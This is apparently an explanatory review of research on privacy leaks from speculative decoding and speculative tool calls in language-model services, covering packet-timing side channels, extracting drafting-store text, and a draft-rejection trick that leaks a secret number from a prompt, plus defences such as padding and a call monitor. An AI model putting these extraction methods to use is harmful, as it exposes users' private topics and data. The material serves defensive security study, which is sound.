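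Long words also make packets larger, so Wei and colleagues padded every token to the same length to isolate the effect of speculation. At temperature 0.3, the classifier still identified about 80% of questions with BiLD and 40–50% with LADE.

Users can extract text from the store that REST uses for drafting, because every accepted draft must come from that store. By prompting the model and noting which tokens arrived together, Wei and colleagues extracted about 200,000 different sequences in three hours. A store built from private conversations would leak in the same way.

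### Attacks on live services

Carlini and Nasr (2024) studied commercial services in *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, mainly by timing packets. The first version of GPT-4 answered easy and hard requests at the same speed, but the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo answered easy requests twice as fast as hard ones. OpenAI had evidently adopted a technique whose speed depends on the text, though the test cannot show which one. On ChatGPT's website, a classifier that used packet timing and size distinguished medical from programming questions about 80% of the time. It also identified the user's language, out of ten, 48–49% of the time.

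They also showed how an attacker who can add text to a prompt, but cannot read the reply, could steal a secret number from the prompt. The attacker asks whether the number starts with a certain digit, phrasing the question so that the draft model always answers "no". If the true answer is "yes", the target model rejects the draft and the second token arrives late. In their test system, the best phrasing revealed the answer 97% of the time.

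Services differ in how much they expose. *NetEcho* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tried to infer which of ten medical topics a conversation was about. Using only the number of tokens that arrived together, it was right 73% of the time on DeepSeek's chatbot, which drafts with multi-token prediction, and 11% of the time on OpenAI's GPT-4o API, about the same as guessing. Using the length of the text in each packet instead raised the GPT-4o figure to 73%.

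Turning speculation off would not stop the leak. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) detected questions about one sensitive topic, money laundering, in traffic from 28 commercial models without relying on speculation.

### What hiding the pattern costs

Wei and colleagues compared several defences at temperature 0.8:

| Defence | BiLD | LADE | REST | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 66% | 100% | |
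| Up to 48 random extra bytes per packet | 5% | 4% | 27% | 5–8 times as much text data |
| Every packet padded to 1,024 bytes | 2% | 3% | 2% | 230 times as much text data |
| Text sent once every 20 rounds | 11% | 9% | 52% | Longer waits between pieces of text |

The percentages are the share of questions identified. The overhead figures count only the text, but packets also carry formatting data, so total traffic grows proportionally less.

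Another defence is to send tokens at a constant rate. Carlini and Nasr calculate that sending one token every 80 milliseconds adds less than 10% to traffic and delays each token by 4 to 13 milliseconds. At one token every 10 milliseconds, the delay almost disappears, but traffic grows by 50–300% because many packets are empty.

OpenAI and Microsoft added random padding after McDonald and Bar Or reported their attack. In a test on one Microsoft-hosted model, the padding lowered the attack's detection score from 97.5% to 92.9% (100% is perfect). McDonald and Bar Or judge that the remaining risk is probably not practical with current techniques. Zhang and colleagues point out that a chatbot built on a padded service usually sends the text on to its own users one token at a time without padding, so those users may not be protected.

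### Rejected drafts that contain private text

In these attacks, the outsider observes the guesses only indirectly. But if the draft model runs on the user's device and the target model runs in the cloud, the cloud provider receives the guesses themselves. Yuan, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Only Disclosure*, give the example of a user who asks whether a $5,000 transfer is possible. The small model can read the user's bank statement and drafts a reply that includes the balance. The large model doesn't have the statement, so it rejects the draft and answers that it depends on the balance. The user sees only this harmless answer, but the provider has already received the balance.

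To test this, researchers hid a six-digit code in a document. The code never appeared in an answer, but in 5 of 48 sessions the complete code reached the cloud in rejected drafts. Their remedy reverses the roles, so that the cloud model streams its own continuation while the device chooses each token and sends back only the text of the answer so far. The provider then learns nothing beyond the answer, which can still contain private information.

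### A question about a lease

Guessed tool calls create the same problem on a larger scale, because each guess can go to a different company. Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost Tool Calls*, illustrate it with a user who asks what the penalty is for ending a lease early. While the target model is still deciding what to do, the system sends three guessed calls:

| Time | Guessed call | Recipient | Does the agent use it? |
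|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 s | Tenant rights and termination penalties | Search engine | Yes |
| 0.15 s | Available apartments nearby | Search engine | No |
| 0.25 s | Current personal loan rates | Loan-rate service | No |

The agent's answer uses only the first search. But the search engine now has a record of someone looking for an apartment, and the loan service has a record of someone pricing a loan. The user asked for neither lookup, and the providers cannot tell that the system was only guessing.

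Mohammadi and colleagues call the last two calls ghost tool calls. These are guessed calls that an outsider can observe and that the agent then abandons. Let S be all the calls the system sends, C the calls it commits, and O(·) what a particular outsider can see of them. The extra exposure is

$$\Delta = O(S) \setminus O(C)$$

Δ is everything the outsider saw only because of speculation. For the lease question, Δ contains the apartment search and the loan request. A correct guess adds only an earlier time stamp, because the provider would have received that call anyway.

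A tool call can reveal information through more than its arguments. A request to a hospital's oncology collection reveals the subject even if the query is empty, and the order and timing of calls can reveal more.

### Why rollback and read-only rules do not help

Discarding a sandbox fork undoes changes to files but cannot remove a query from a search provider's log, so any protection has to act before the agent sends the call.

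The read-only rule does not help either, because a search reveals its query without changing anything. The rule even steers speculation towards searches and lookups, which reveal the most about what the user wants. Access lists have a similar gap, because they determine whether the agent may contact a provider but not whether it should do so before it knows it needs to.

### Three tests and twelve policies

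To measure the leak, Mohammadi and colleagues gave each task a hidden label, such as a health, legal or financial topic. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.7, acted as the adversary. It saw what the tool providers would have recorded and picked one label from a list. They ran three tests, all with simulated tools:

- **Fixed plan.** They wrote 30 tasks by hand and fixed the calls that the agent would finally use. Any difference between policies therefore comes from the guessed calls.
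- **Model-planned.** A language model proposed the guesses and the final plan for the same 30 tasks.
- **Replay.** A model planned 150 tasks, and the system put the same recorded guesses through every policy. The adversary had 150 labels to choose from, so random guessing would be right 0.7% of the time instead of 3.3%.

They repeated each task three times. The table shows how often the adversary found the label under each of the twelve policies. A dash means the policy was not part of that test.

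| Policy | Fixed plan | Model-planned | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No speculation | 44% | 34% | 8.0% |
| Send every guess | 97% | 49% | 10.4% |
| Send guesses only to read-only tools | 97% | 49% | 12.4% |
| Send guesses only to tools on an access list | 97% | 49% | 10.4% |
| Remove sensitive text after the agent commits | 97% | 50% | 10.4% |
| Remove personal data from free text before sending | – | 47% | 11.8% |
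| Block calls that contain listed sensitive terms | – | 33% | 7.8% |
| Track sensitive terms field by field | – | – | 7.1% |
| Refuse every call labelled sensitive | 44% | 31% | 7.8% |
| Hold back guesses that are unlikely to be needed | – | 32% | 8.0% |
| Rewrite sensitive arguments in general terms | 53% | 4% | 2.9% |
| Run the call on a local substitute | 42% | 0% | 0.0% |

In the fixed-plan test, speculation raised the number of calls per task from one to four and the adversary's success rate from 44% to 97%. The read-only rule, the access list and the clean-up after commitment made no difference. The 44% rate without speculation shows that the one call the agent needed already revealed a lot.

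Speculation itself had a much smaller effect when a model planned the calls. The adversary's success rose from 34% to 49%, with overlapping confidence intervals, and in the replay test it rose by only 2.4 percentage points. The largest gap comes from tasks whose plans the researchers wrote, so it is a poor estimate of the average leak.

The figures of 0% and 4% need similar care. They are well below the 34% without speculation, so rewriting and local substitutes must also hide calls that the agent would have made anyway. In a larger model-planned run, no calls reached a provider when the local substitute was used. The drop from 49% therefore includes protection for the agent's ordinary calls as well as for its guesses.

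Removing personal data from tool calls before sending them had little effect because the filter removes things like names and phone numbers. A search for tenant rights contains none of these but still reveals the topic. In a test with nine tasks, the adversary identified every label from the tool names and arguments, five from the tool names and destinations, and three from the tool names alone.

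The results also held outside the simulation. In live searches on DuckDuckGo, the adversary succeeded 49% of the time when the system sent every guess and 4% of the time with rewriting. An adversary who saw only network addresses, sizes and timing did no better than chance, but the addresses in that test did not name the topic, whereas real addresses sometimes do.

### Checking a call before it leaves

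Mohammadi and colleagues propose a monitor between the agent and every outside service. The operator writes rules, which they call a contract, and the monitor applies them to each call in this order:

1. **Block** the call if its tool or destination is not on the operator's list.
2. **Defer** a guess if the chance that the agent will need it is below a threshold, such as 0.7. The monitor checks the call again if the agent commits to it, and otherwise never sends it.
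3. **Rewrite** highly sensitive arguments in general terms.
4. **Substitute** a local tool if the rules do not allow an outside provider to see the call.
5. **Defer** the call if the task has used up its allowance of sensitive calls, for example five.

If a call passes all five steps, the monitor sends it unchanged. In the lease example, the search engine could receive a general query instead of the apartment search. A local substitute could answer the loan request, so the loan service would receive nothing.

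The paper proves that forbidden information cannot reach an outsider through a guess if three assumptions hold. Every call must go through the monitor before any log, cache or retry queue receives it. The labels that mark arguments and destinations as sensitive must be correct. Rewriting and substitution must remove the sensitive part.

The prototype does not meet the second assumption. On 394 calls, its labels matched those from Claude Opus 4.7 for 73% of destinations but only 31% of arguments, because it labelled every argument "intent-revealing". This errs on the side of caution, so it may make rewriting look more protective than it would be with a more selective labeller. In a separate test, the researchers deliberately mislabelled about 20% of sensitive items as public. The adversary's success rate rose to 5.8% with rewriting and 7.8% with substitutes, compared with 11.6% when the system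 sent every guess.

The proof also assumes that the company running the language model is trusted. If the agent uses a model over the internet, that company sees the user's request and all the guesses before the monitor does.

### The price in speed and answer quality

On tasks with at least three guessed calls in parallel, the median time was 5.00 seconds without speculation and 4.38 seconds when the system sent every guess, a saving of 12.3%. The saving was 11.3% with rewriting, 12.9% with deferral and 9.6% with local substitutes. The figure for deferral is surprising because a deferred call cannot start early. Mohammadi and colleagues use these times to rank the policies, not to predict speed-ups in practice.

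Raising the threshold for deferral reduces the leak but leaves little speculation. In a separate run on the 150 replayed tasks, a threshold of 0.7 cut the adversary's success rate from 10.4% to 4.7%. It also cut the number of calls per task from 8 to 1, because the planner assigned its guesses an average probability of only about 0.35.

Answer quality differed little across the twelve policies. A language model graded the final answers on 30 tasks, and success rates ranged from 77% to 83%, with overlapping confidence intervals. Rewriting, substitution and deferral each scored 79%, compared with 83% for no speculation. But the tools were simulated, so the test is weak evidence of how a real substitute would compare with a real search engine.

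Rewriting and substitution also conflict with exact match. A general query about housing doesn't match the search that the target model later requests, so if the agent uses the result anyway, the speed-up is no longer lossless. Mohammadi and colleagues suggest, as an improvement for substitutes, sending the real search once the target model requests it, but then the guess saves no time on that call.
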